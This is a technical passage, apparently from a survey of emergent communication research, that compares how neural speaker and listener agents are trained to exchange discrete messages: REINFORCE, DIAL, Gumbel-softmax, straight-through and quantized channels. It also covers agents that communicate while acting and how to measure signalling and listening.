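Chaabouni and colleagues tested the penalty with ten runs per setting. The mean training accuracies were:

| Candidates | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 1,024 | 76.0% | 98.3% |

Without the penalty, the runs with 1,024 candidates also varied widely. A larger candidate set probably makes training more fragile because more distractors resemble the target, so a small change in the message is more likely to mislead the listener.

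Without the penalty, how badly training goes depends on the weight of the entropy bonus. When Chaabouni and colleagues varied both weights in the game with 1,024 candidates, training without the penalty was chaotic at an entropy weight of 0.0001, ending at about 40% accuracy, and most stable at 0.01. A better entropy weight might recover part of the 22 points, but it wouldn't replace the penalty, because training with the penalty was more stable than the best setting without it and worked with any entropy weight from 0 to 0.01. However, a larger penalty made the agents learn more slowly.

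### A channel that loses symbols

*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, from 2025, keeps this speaker and its loss but also trains the listener by reward. The listener samples a candidate from its probabilities, and both agents receive 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong. The listener has its own value head and entropy bonus.

On a clean channel, the listener trained by reward learned more slowly than the one trained with labels but ended up more accurate. It reached 99% with 1,024 candidates and 97% with 4,096, compared with 96% and 88% for the listener trained with labels. This is surprising, because labels carry more information than rewards. The researchers attribute the gain to the value head's loss, but the two listeners also score candidates differently. The listener trained with labels uses cosines without a temperature, which keeps all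 its probabilities tiny, while the one trained by reward uses dot products, which can grow much larger and allow confident choices. This difference in scoring may explain some or all of the gain.

The researchers then made the channel unreliable. It replaces each symbol, independently and with a fixed probability, by a marker that means "unknown". The speaker never finds out which symbols got through. Masking half the symbols from the start delayed learning, so the researchers raised the noise gradually over the first 300,000 of 750,000 training steps. This got the agents communicating earlier but didn't change their final score. Pairs trained with 1,024 candidates reached these accuracies:

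| Training channel | Candidates in test | No symbols masked | Half masked on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,024 | 99% | 11% |
| Clean | 4,096 | 97% | 6% |
| Half masked | 1,024 | 99% | 82% |
| Half masked | 4,096 | 97% | 68% |

Training with noise did not hurt performance on a clean channel. With 4,096 candidates, the pair trained with noise scored around 75% with five symbols hidden, about the same as the pair trained without noise scored with one hidden. The researchers conclude that noise leads the speaker to build redundancy into its messages, while agents trained on a clean channel come to depend on every symbol.

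The table doesn't establish this by itself, because the clean-trained listener had never seen the "unknown" marker. Ten symbols also allow a lot of redundancy without any special effort. If every photograph had a random ten-symbol message and the listener had memorized them all, it would still find the target among 1,024 candidates about 95% of the time with half the symbols masked.

A better test is to freeze each speaker and train a new listener on its masked messages. The researchers did this with 4,096 candidates and slightly distorted photographs. The new listeners reached 36% with the clean-trained speaker and 41% with the noise-trained one. The distortion makes these scores hard to compare with those in the table. The small gap between them suggests that the noise-trained speaker's messages are somewhat more redundant, but that most of the pair's robustness probably comes from the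 listener learning to read incomplete messages.

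## Training by passing gradients through the channel

REINFORCE gives the speaker one reward for a whole message, whereas backpropagating the listener's loss would give it a gradient for each symbol. Because gradients can't pass through discrete symbols, researchers either make the channel continuous during training or send discrete symbols and compute the gradients as if the channel were continuous.

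### Learning to send one bit

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares training by reward with training by gradients in games where agents act and send each other bits. The agents use Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the total reward that will follow each possible action. An agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that 5% of the time it picks one at random.

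At every step, the agent's network receives an observation, the last message from the other agents, the agent's own last action and the agent's number. It turns each into an embedding of 128 numbers and adds the four together. Two recurrent layers combine the sum with their stored state from earlier steps, and the output layers predict the reward for each action.

In the first method, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), the network also predicts the reward for each possible message, and the agent chooses a message the same way it chooses an action. The agent learns which messages to send only from rewards. In the second, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), the network outputs a real number as its message, which goes straight into the other agent's network at the next step. When the recipient's prediction is wrong, backpropagation carries the error back through the message into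 the sender's weights.

The games allow only bits, so the agents have to stop using real numbers at some point. During training, DIAL adds random noise to m and passes the sum through a logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

received value = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + noise))

In testing there is no noise, and the recipient gets 1 if m is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

The noise makes small differences in m useless. Suppose a sender outputs 0.5 for one situation and −0.5 for another. Foerster and colleagues usually added noise with a standard deviation of 2, which would flip the sign of either message in 40% of rounds. If the sender outputs 6 and −6, the sign flips only about once in 740 rounds, and the received values are nearly always close to 1 or 0. Clearer messages lower the recipient's loss, so the gradient pushes the two outputs apart. By the end of training, replacing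 the received value with a bit changes very little. Without noise, the messages stayed near the middle of the range.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much the agents gain by sending more than one bit. In a game where agents had to report a digit from 0 to 9, Foerster and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5. Agents that could send only one bit packed extra information into intermediate values, and their performance fell to about 70% of its training level once they had to use real bits. Agents that could send four bits, which is enough for ten digits, lost no performance.

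### Prisoners and digits

One of the tasks was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, the warden takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and can flip the switch. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has visited the room, which frees them all if true and condemns them all if false. The switch is a one-bit message to the next visitor. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies.

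With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 games. The agents trained with DIAL used the switch to record whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights did best. RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. DIAL with separate weights performed similarly to RIAL with shared weights, so sharing weights also mattered a great deal.

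In the digit game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's after exchanging four bits. DIAL with shared weights learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In another game, each agent saw a red or green digit and could send one bit, about either the digit's colour or its parity (odd or even). Parity was worth twice as much as colour. DIAL again did far better than RIAL, which fluctuated around poor solutions.

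Foerster and colleagues explain the failure of RIAL with a simplified game. Each agent sees a random bit, the first sends a one-bit message, and the second chooses 0 or 1 as its action. The reward is 1 if the two observed bits and the action add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Until the second agent's choice depends on the message, either message leads to rewards of 1 and −1 equally often, so the first agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

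The gradient that DIAL sends back doesn't average out in this way, because it also depends on what the second agent saw and did. Even before training, the second agent's network responds slightly to the message, though the response may be too weak to change its choice. The gradient shows how to shift the message to make the resulting prediction more accurate. But if the network didn't respond to the message at all, this gradient would be zero too.

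### Drawing a symbol smoothly

DIAL's noisy unit handles one bit at a time. For larger vocabularies, most researchers use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing one symbol at random. It starts from an exact way of drawing a symbol. For each symbol k with probability pₖ, the speaker draws a number uₖ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

gₖ = −log(−log uₖ)

This is called Gumbel noise. The speaker then sends the symbol with the highest total log pₖ + gₖ.

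To see why this picks each symbol with the right probability, let Eₖ = −log uₖ. This is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens once per minute on average. The total becomes

log pₖ + gₖ = log pₖ − log Eₖ = −log(Eₖ / pₖ)

so the highest total belongs to the symbol with the smallest Eₖ / pₖ. That quantity is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that rings pₖ times per minute on average. If several such alarms are running, the chance that alarm k rings first is its share of the total rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so this share is pₖ.

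All the randomness now comes from the numbers uₖ, which don't depend on the speaker's weights. For any given noise, the totals change smoothly when the weights change, and only the last step, picking the highest total, is abrupt. The Gumbel-softmax replaces this step with a softmax at temperature τ:

yₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Suppose the speaker gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2. The totals are −0.59, −0.30 and −1.81, so B wins this draw although A is more likely. The last column shows how fast B's share of the relaxed message changes with B's score:

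| Temperature | A | B | C | Rate of change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

At a low temperature, the message is almost a single symbol, but the gradients become erratic. At a temperature of 0.05, the rate of change is close to zero in most rounds but can reach 5 when two symbols are nearly tied. At a temperature of 1, it never exceeds 0.25. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the trade-off as low bias but high variance at low temperatures.

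At temperature 1, the listener receives a blend of 38% of A's embedding, 51% of B's and 11% of C's. The exact proportions can carry information that a single symbol can't, and the agents lose that information when they switch to single symbols for testing. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) still trains on blends at temperature 1 and switches to single symbols afterwards.

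### Sending one thing and differentiating another

The straight-through estimator removes this mismatch. In the example, the speaker sends (0, 1, 0), which is simply B, but backpropagation treats the message as if it had been (0.38, 0.51, 0.11). In *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), a single line does this:

message = stopgrad(hard − soft) + soft

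Backpropagation treats the part marked "stopgrad" as constant. Here that part is (−0.38, 0.49, −0.11). Adding the soft version gives (0, 1, 0), but only the soft version contributes to the gradient.

The straight-through estimator's gradient is biased, meaning it is slightly wrong even when averaged over many rounds. It relies on how the loss would change if the message contained slightly more B and slightly less A, but the listener never receives such a message. REINFORCE uses only the results of symbols the speaker actually sends.

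Suppose the speaker sends A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the listener's loss is 1 for A and 0 for B. The true gradient on B's score is −0.24. If the loss for a blend with a share x of B is (1 − x)², its slope is −2 at A and 0 at B. The simplest straight-through estimator, without Gumbel noise, multiplies this slope by 0.24, the rate at which B's probability changes with its score. It gives −0.48 when the speaker sends A and 0 when it sends B, for an average of −0.29.

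*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) attributes the bias to swapping the order of averaging and computing the loss. The estimator differentiates the loss of the average message, which is 0.36 in the example, instead of the average loss, which is 0.6. The estimated gradient still has the right direction here, but it could point the wrong way if mixing a little B into A made the loss rise before it fell.

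### Ten thousand symbols

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made this method popular. An LSTM speaker received features of one photograph and described it in up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. An LSTM listener had to use the description to find the photograph among 127 distractors. The agents trained on more than 74,000 photographs of everyday scenes.

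REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and produced less successful protocols. Agents trained with the straight-through method also learned faster when they could send longer messages, but agents trained with REINFORCE did not. This is probably because the straight-through method gives each symbol its own gradient from the listener.

REINFORCE performed better when messages were a single symbol. Havrylov and Titov speculate that in this easier setting, an unbiased gradient matters more than a steady one. They gave REINFORCE a running baseline and an adaptive learning rate, but not the penalty on sudden changes that later greatly helped the speaker in the running example, so their results understate how well REINFORCE can perform.

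They also tried relaxed messages without the straight-through step. When these agents had to use symbols in testing, their success rate dropped by up to 20%. This may be partly because an LSTM listener updates its state after each symbol, so a small difference at the start can grow by the end of the message.

Since the straight-through gradient is biased, Havrylov and Titov checked whether it at least pointed roughly the right way. If δ is the estimated gradient and J(u) the average loss with weights u, then for a small number ε

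[J(u + εδ) − J(u − εδ)] / 2ε ≈ δ · ∇J(u)

The left side requires only two measurements of the loss, one after a small step along δ and one after an equal step in the opposite direction. With ε = 0.01 and losses of 2.003 and 1.998, respectively, the result is 0.25. A positive result means that the angle between δ and the true gradient is less than 90 degrees, so a small enough step against δ lowers the loss.

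After 400 updates, the result was positive more than 99% of the time. An earlier theorem shows that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate, methods with this property reach a point where the true gradient is zero. However, the check doesn't measure how close the two directions are, and if they were 89 degrees apart, nearly all of each step would be wasted.

Later researchers often chose the method for practical reasons. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses it instead of REINFORCE because there are so many possible messages that the gradient either takes a lot of computation to calculate directly or is noisy when estimated. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, found that longer messages helped agents trained this way handle new combinations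 of attributes, but that larger vocabularies made them worse at it.

### Rounding the message

A speaker can also output a list of real numbers and round each one. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2023) calls this quantization. The speaker scales its numbers to between 0 and 1, then rounds each to one of a fixed number of levels. With ten levels, (0.12, 0.52, 0.91) becomes (1, 5, 9), and the listener receives (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). If the agents also round during training, a straight-through estimator treats the rounding as if it left the numbers unchanged.

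Carmeli and colleagues used messages of 100 numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels. Their agents identified an object with four attributes among 10,000 candidates without errors. With photographs, they chose correctly from 100 candidates 96% of the time, although in that task the speaker could see all the candidates. Rounding the numbers only during testing worked about as well as rounding them during training too.

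Agents trained with the Gumbel-softmax did much worse, and their speakers often used the same message for different targets. The table shows how many distinct messages each speaker sent for about 1,000 test targets. Some Gumbel-softmax speakers sent a single symbol, and others a sequence:

| Targets | Gumbel-softmax, one symbol | Gumbel-softmax, sequence | Quantized, one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 objects | 58 | 948 | 1,000 |
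| 1,024 photographs | 16 | 391 | 1,016 |
| 1,001 sentences | 8 | 116 | 1,001 |

However, the channels differed greatly in size. A list of 100 numbers, each with ten levels, allows 10^100 messages, while the Gumbel-softmax speaker had about a million possible sequences for the objects and only 100 single symbols. Carmeli and colleagues searched extensively for the best vocabulary size and message length for the Gumbel-softmax, so careless settings don't explain its poor results. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the larger channel.

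Unlike ordinary symbols, quantized levels also have an order. Confusing levels 4 and 5 does little harm because they are close together, whereas symbols D and E start out unrelated. This advantage disappears with only two levels, but two levels still worked as well as more on the objects when the lists had at least 50 numbers and the agents rounded during training. Even 50 two-level numbers can carry 50 bits, far more than the 14 needed to distinguish 10,000 objects.

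*Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) builds on a method that avoids the bias. The speaker adds a random offset to its number before rounding, and the listener, which also knows the offset, subtracts it afterwards. Suppose the levels are multiples of 0.25, the speaker's number is 0.43 and the offset is 0.08. The sum is 0.51, which rounds to 0.5, and the listener recovers 0.42. If the offsets are spread evenly over one rounding step, the remaining error is random noise that doesn't depend on the speaker's number. The discrete channel then behaves exactly like a continuous one with noise, and backpropagation through it is unbiased. But the offset changes between rounds, so a symbol has no fixed meaning without it.

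### Comparing the methods

*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of turning numbers into bits and found that none was best in every game. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison. Both used DIAL, so only the way of producing bits varied.

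The plain straight-through method sends 1 if m is above 0 and 0 otherwise, adds no noise, and passes the gradient back unchanged. The other methods are DIAL's noisy logistic unit, the Gumbel-softmax, and straight-through versions of both, which send bits during training as well as testing.

In the first two games below, each agent receives a number, broadcasts a message and has to decide whether all the agents received the same number. The score is the number of agents that decide correctly. In the third game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and a listener has to move there. Scores closer to zero are better in this game. In the last row, a stronger method replaces Q-learning for training the listener's actions.

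| Game | Plain straight-through | Noisy logistic | Noisy logistic, straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Gumbel-softmax, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 256 numbers | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.76 |
| 10 agents, 2 numbers, bit errors | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 9.84 |
| Landmarks, Q-learning | −32.2 | −22.3 | −30.0 | −21.5 | −24.2 |
| Landmarks, stronger method | −23.5 | −13.1 | −13.3 | −14.1 | −15.2 |

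After 5,000 training iterations, the plain method had a near-perfect score in the first game. The others barely improved before iteration 15,000, because their outputs first had to grow large enough to stand out from the noise.

In the second game, the channel flipped one random bit of the three-bit message half the time. The agents could overcome this by using, for example, 000 for one number and 111 for the other, since a single error would still leave two correct bits. Agents trained with any of the four noisy methods learned codes that largely or completely survived the errors. Agents trained with the plain method sent the same message for both numbers and scored about as well as guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps because it makes the agents try different messages.

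Vanneste and colleagues recommend the straight-through version of the noisy logistic unit because it was the only method that didn't fail in any game, although it was the second worst in the landmark game with Q-learning. Their Gumbel-softmax agents still drew symbols at random during testing, which they blame for some of the agents' mistakes. This problem is easy to avoid, since Havrylov and Titov got slightly better results in one of their tests by always picking the most likely symbol than by drawing at random.

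*VQEL* (Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) compared the straight-through Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE in a discrimination game. The speaker sent four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the listener chose from 100 candidates. The paper also tested a codebook, a learned list of vectors with one for each symbol. At each position in the message, the speaker computes a vector and sends the symbol whose codebook vector is nearest. An extra loss keeps the speaker's vectors close to those in the codebook.

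In the main method, the speaker first plays the game with itself. It reads its own message as codebook vectors and uses a straight-through estimator to pass the gradient from its listening part to its speaking part. It then plays with another agent, sending only symbols, and learns with REINFORCE.

| Training | Attribute lists | Coloured shapes | Black-and-white shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
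| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 78% | 82% | 81% | 90% |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| Codebook, no self-play | 28% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Codebook, self-play first | 86% | 91% | 93% | 91% |

REINFORCE beat the straight-through method on all three kinds of pictures, the reverse of the 2017 result. This game has only 10,000 possible messages, which makes it closer to the single-symbol case, where Havrylov and Titov also found that REINFORCE performed better. On attribute lists, REINFORCE was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between runs. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah attribute this to the one-hot inputs, which don't give the speaker degrees of similarity between objects to use.

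*CtD* reports that when agents described single properties such as "blue", quantized messages gave better results than the Gumbel-softmax, and a codebook gave better results still. The Gumbel-softmax speakers used only about two thirds of their vocabulary. But on objects with five attributes, agents that learned the codebook from scratch reached 25% accuracy, compared with 100% for agents that had first practised through self-play on groups of objects sharing one property. The same kind of practice didn't help speakers trained with the Gumbel-softmax.

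### Whether the agents are still separate

A speaker that receives the listener's gradients learns from information that a separate agent wouldn't have. Computing the gradients requires the listener's weights, and they show whether each number in the message should go up or down. Foerster and colleagues compare this feedback to the quick nonverbal signals that people give each other in conversation. A frown can show a speaker that something was unclear, but it contains far less information than a gradient.

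When gradients pass through the channel, the speaker and listener are effectively one network during training. This matters to researchers who want to explain how independent agents could come to share a code. It matters little to engineers. Foerster and colleagues, for example, describe robots that train together in a simulator and afterwards communicate only through a limited channel.

The self-play experiment shows that agents can benefit from gradients without exchanging them. In the first stage, all gradients stay inside one agent. In the second, only symbols and rewards pass between agents. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah also froze the speaker after self-play and let a new listener learn its code. These pairs scored 85%, 89%, 92% and 90% on the four kinds of input, almost as high as when the speaker kept learning. The speaker had invented nearly the whole protocol by itself, and the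 listener only had to learn it. Pairs in which both agents first developed separate codes and then had to agree on one did at least as well, scoring 90%, 91%, 92% and 94%.

### Whether symbols arise by themselves

All these methods impose discreteness on the agents. In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) asked whether discreteness would arise on its own. Their speaker sent two real numbers through a noiseless channel, and they trained both agents with ordinary backpropagation.

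Each object had five properties, such as size and darkness. The speaker saw a set of objects and one of ten instructions, each asking for the object with the most or the least of one property. The listener saw either the same objects in a different order or an entirely different set, and had to output the object that fitted the instruction. When the sets differed, the speaker couldn't simply describe its own target, because the listener's target was another object.

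After training, the messages formed separate clusters, mostly one for each instruction. Lan and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the instructions with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The score was at least 0.90 in seven of eight versions of the game and 0.54 in the other. They also replaced the speaker's messages with the average of ten messages from the same cluster. In the version with the same ten objects, where each instruction picked out a different one, accuracy barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.4%, so the listener was using little more than the identity of the cluster.

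This is good evidence that a continuous channel can produce discrete messages, but the game made that result likely. The speaker received its instruction as a one-hot vector with ten options, so the most useful thing to communicate was already discrete. A speaker describing a photograph would have no such list of options. The agents' accuracy was also fairly low, ranging from 28% to 64%, so it is unclear whether the messages would still form clusters if the agents learned to send more detail.

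In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, messages sent without noise stayed near the middle of the range, even though the prisoners only needed to send one bit. Agents that needed to send more than a bit used intermediate values whenever the noise was weak enough. The agents with pretrained visual networks, described earlier, also seem to have used the extra precision of a continuous channel, because they were much less accurate when they had to send a single symbol. Training puts little pressure on agents to give up this precision when it helps them tell photographs apart.

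## Agents that send messages while acting in an environment

In most of the games described so far, the listener responds to a message with a single choice. In a simulated world, agents may take dozens of steps before they earn a reward, and each agent may have to decide at every step what to do and what to send. Because these agents can earn high rewards without using messages, researchers also need a measure other than reward to tell whether they communicate.

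### Building what the speaker sees

A small step in this direction keeps the single message but lets the listener act many times. In *Learning to Communicate and Solve Visual Blocks-World Tasks*, Zhang, Lewis and colleagues (2019) gave a speaker a picture of stacked blocks and had a listener rebuild the structure on a ten-by-ten grid of squares. The blocks measured one, two or three squares on each side.

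The speaker's convolutional network turns the picture into an embedding, and an LSTM turns the embedding into 15 symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The listener's LSTM reads the whole message once and produces one vector. Before each action, the listener joins this vector to an embedding of the blocks it has placed so far, and further layers compute probabilities for 31 actions. Thirty of them drop a block of one of the three sizes in one of the ten columns, and the last declares the structure finished. A wrong block ends the attempt. The message vector stays the same during construction, so the listener has to use the embedding of the placed blocks to track which part of the message it has already carried out.

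Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training the listener's actions. Some listeners learned to copy one fixed building order, from left to right and bottom to top. Others received a reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for a wrong one, either immediately or only at the end of the attempt. Gradients passed from the listener to the speaker through a Gumbel-softmax. The agents trained on structures of up to 15 or 25 blocks.

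With all three methods, the agents completed nearly all structures within the range of sizes they had trained on. On larger structures, they did worse than a single network that could see both the target and the construction, so communicating about many blocks accounted for much of the difficulty. Listeners with immediate rewards got furthest before their first mistake, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the freedom to build in any order. With 30 blocks to place, the listener that had copied a fixed order put nearly all its probability on one action at every step. The listener with immediate rewards initially put less than half on its most likely action. Drawing its actions at random from its probabilities reduced its progress only modestly, so most of its other options must also have been correct.

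Agents with delayed rewards performed somewhat worse but reused short sequences of symbols much more often. To find out whether these sequences mattered, the researchers sent artificial messages to the listeners and counted how many actions each took before it broke the rules by which they had generated the structures:

| Training on up to 25 blocks | Random symbols | One frequent sequence, then random symbols | Only frequent sequences |
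|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 6.34 | 6.70 | 6.04 |
| Immediate rewards | 5.47 | 6.58 | 7.24 |
| Delayed rewards | 2.75 | 4.27 | 7.14 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent sequences carry more meaning for the agents with delayed rewards. But the count is an indirect measure because it does not record which structure the listener built. A listener might also just behave more normally when a message resembles those it received in training.

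### One network with several outputs

An agent that acts and talks at the same time needs a separate output for each. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives a small example with two agents and ten steps. Each agent has a private number (0, 1 or 2) that it sees only at the start. At every step, it must choose one action that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's.

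A recurrent network similar to an LSTM keeps a state of 128 numbers, and three output layers take this state as input. One selects a symbol and the other two select the actions. One of the seven symbols stands for silence, and sending any other symbol slightly reduces the reward.

The agents remembered their own numbers and learned their partners' numbers from messages, as the task required. A simple classifier could read an agent's own number from its state at every step, long after the number had disappeared from the input. The classifier's accuracy on the partner's number rose from chance to 99.9% after two rounds of messages. Messages also raised the agents' accuracy on the action that depends on the partner from 33.3%, which is chance, to 91.1%. The agents chose the other action correctly 97.5% of the time with or without messages.

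Because speaking carried a penalty, the agents also had to learn when a message was worth sending. Each received an echo of its own last symbol, which the channel sometimes corrupted. When Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch between symbol and echo at step 1, the agent became 36 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. A mismatch at step 3 raised that probability by less than three points. By then the partner could usually identify the number, and the extra message improved its accuracy by only about one point, compared with 25 points at the earlier step.

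### Many agents and many objects

With more than two agents, an agent can receive several messages at once, and the number may vary from one world to the next. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, designed a network to handle this. Their agents move around a flat world with coloured landmarks and can turn their gaze to any location. Each agent has a private goal that specifies an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a location and the agent that should perform the action. For example, the red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark, but the blue agent is not told this.

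At every step, each agent can send one of 20 symbols to all the others or pay nothing and stay silent. The agents have no common sense of direction, because each sees the world rotated by a different random angle. A symbol for "the landmark at the top" would therefore be useless. All the agents share one reward and one set of weights, and the network works like this:

1. For each agent it can hear, the network runs a message module of two layers. The module receives that agent's latest symbol and has a memory of 32 numbers, so it can combine symbols that arrive one after another. All message modules have the same weights.
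2. For each visible object, the network runs an object module, which receives properties such as position and colour. All object modules share their weights too.
3. A pooling step uses a softmax to merge the outputs of all message modules into one list of 256 numbers, and the outputs of all object modules into another. The lists keep this length however many agents and objects there are.
4. A final module receives the two lists, the agent's private goal and a memory of its own.
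5. This module outputs a movement and a direction of gaze, both with a little random noise, along with scores for the symbols. A Gumbel-softmax turns the scores into a symbol.

The modules also update their memories at every step:

new memory = tanh(old memory + change + noise)

The tanh function keeps every number between −1 and 1. Because the weights are shared, the network treats a symbol the same way regardless of who sent it. Pooling allows trained agents to be placed in worlds with more landmarks or agents than they had in training. When an agent received conflicting instructions from two others, which never happened in training, it followed the average of the two.

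Mordatch and Abbeel made the simulation, including collisions, differentiable, so backpropagation could run from the reward through every movement and symbol. Bogin and colleagues object that this works only if the world's physics is known and differentiable.

Two additional rewards helped shape the protocol. The first is for predicting goals. Each message module also outputs a guess **ĝ** of the sender's private goal **g**, and at the end of the episode the agents receive

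goal reward = −‖**ĝ** − **g**‖²

summed over all pairs of agents. The guess plays no part in choosing actions, but the reward encourages agents to send symbols that make their goals easy to guess. Mordatch and Abbeel found that it helped training avoid poor solutions in more complex worlds.

The second reward keeps the vocabulary small. For every symbol sent, the agents receive approximately the logarithm of that symbol's share of all symbols sent so far. The reward is −0.69 for a symbol with a 50% share and −4.6 for one with a 1% share, so popular symbols become more popular. Allowing fewer symbols from the start worked badly because the agents got stuck using one symbol for several concepts. With the reward, they tried many symbols early in training and later dropped most of them.

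Both rewards make the outcome less spontaneous than the task alone would suggest. Mordatch and Abbeel say the pressure for a small vocabulary is one reason the agents combined symbols, and Rita and colleagues warn against building in this kind of encouragement.

### Words, pointing and pushing

In the main experiments, the agents could see the landmarks but not each other. Without symbols, the best they could do was move to the middle of all the landmarks, for an average reward of −0.92. With symbols, the reward rose to −0.33 in training, where the Gumbel-softmax allowed blends of symbols, and to −0.39 in testing with single symbols. The switch to single symbols removed about a tenth of the improvement.

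Two agents developed separate symbols for landmark colours and action types. A typical message was a symbol for "go to" followed by one for "green". The action came first because moving takes time. On receiving "go to", the other agent set off for the middle of the landmarks, then turned towards the right one when the colour arrived. With three agents, they also developed symbols for individual agents, and symbol order was no longer fixed. An agent whose goal concerned only itself stayed silent.

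The agents formed no symbols for anything that was obvious from the situation. If there was only one landmark or one type of action, they never mentioned it. Mordatch and Abbeel assigned the English labels by hand. They use plots and videos to show how consistently the agents used the symbols, but they don't give a score.

The researchers then removed the symbols and let the agents see one another. An agent whose goal was to get a second agent to a landmark looked at that landmark, and the second agent followed its gaze. When gaze was invisible, the first agent moved to the landmark itself to guide the second there, although it earned no reward for its own position. When the second agent could neither see nor hear the first, the first pushed it to the landmark.

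### Signalling without listening

Lazaridou and Baroni recommend first asking whether agents in such environments use their messages in any meaningful way. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) divide this question into two. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if at least one message would make it behave differently than it would without one. Peters and colleagues use a looser definition of positive listening, which also covers an agent that processes a message and then disregards it.

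Signalling can occur without listening. Suppose the speaker sends A when a coin lands heads and B when it lands tails, and the listener can also see the coin. The messages identify the state perfectly, and the pair wins every round. But if someone swapped an A for a B, the listener would still choose correctly, because it relies on the coin.

Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents. Two agents each saw a new random table of payoffs in every round, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

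speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

This is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated, and at most 0.69 with two actions. Agents that sent random messages scored below 0.02. The trained agents scored much higher, which looked like evidence that they were announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training with some changes:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
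|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Every message replaced by a random one before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The second row shows that the agents were not sending messages to inform each other, since no message reached its recipient. The relationship between messages and actions came from the network's layout. The message output and the action output read the same internal layer, which training had arranged by the action the agent was about to take. Even an output layer with random weights will tend to produce different symbols before different actions if it reads such a layer. With separate networks for messages and actions, nearly all of the relationship disappeared. The messages were also redundant, because both agents could see both payoff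 tables.

To test whether an agent listens, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, try every possible message, and measure how much the recipient's action probabilities change. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight, it was within 2% of the value it would have if messages had no effect.

Tests of whether an agent listens need to hold the situation fixed, because averaging over situations can hide the effect of messages. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the listener's best reply depends on the payoff table. Over many random tables, the listener will choose each of its two actions half the time after any given message. A measure that pools all the games will show no relationship between messages and actions, even though the listener uses every message.

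Switching the channel off after training is also a poor test. The agents may fail because they never received an empty message during training, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents trained with a channel to agents trained without one.

### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues turned the two concepts into the training bonuses mentioned earlier. Let H be the entropy of the speaker's symbol choice in one situation, H̄ the entropy of its choices averaged over all situations, and H\* the set level of randomness. The speaker's extra loss is

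signalling loss = −λ H̄ + (H − H\*)²

where λ is a fixed weight. It would seem simpler to push H all the way to zero, so that each situation had one definite symbol. Eccles and colleagues found that this led to poor solutions, probably because the gradient of the entropy becomes infinite as a choice becomes certain.

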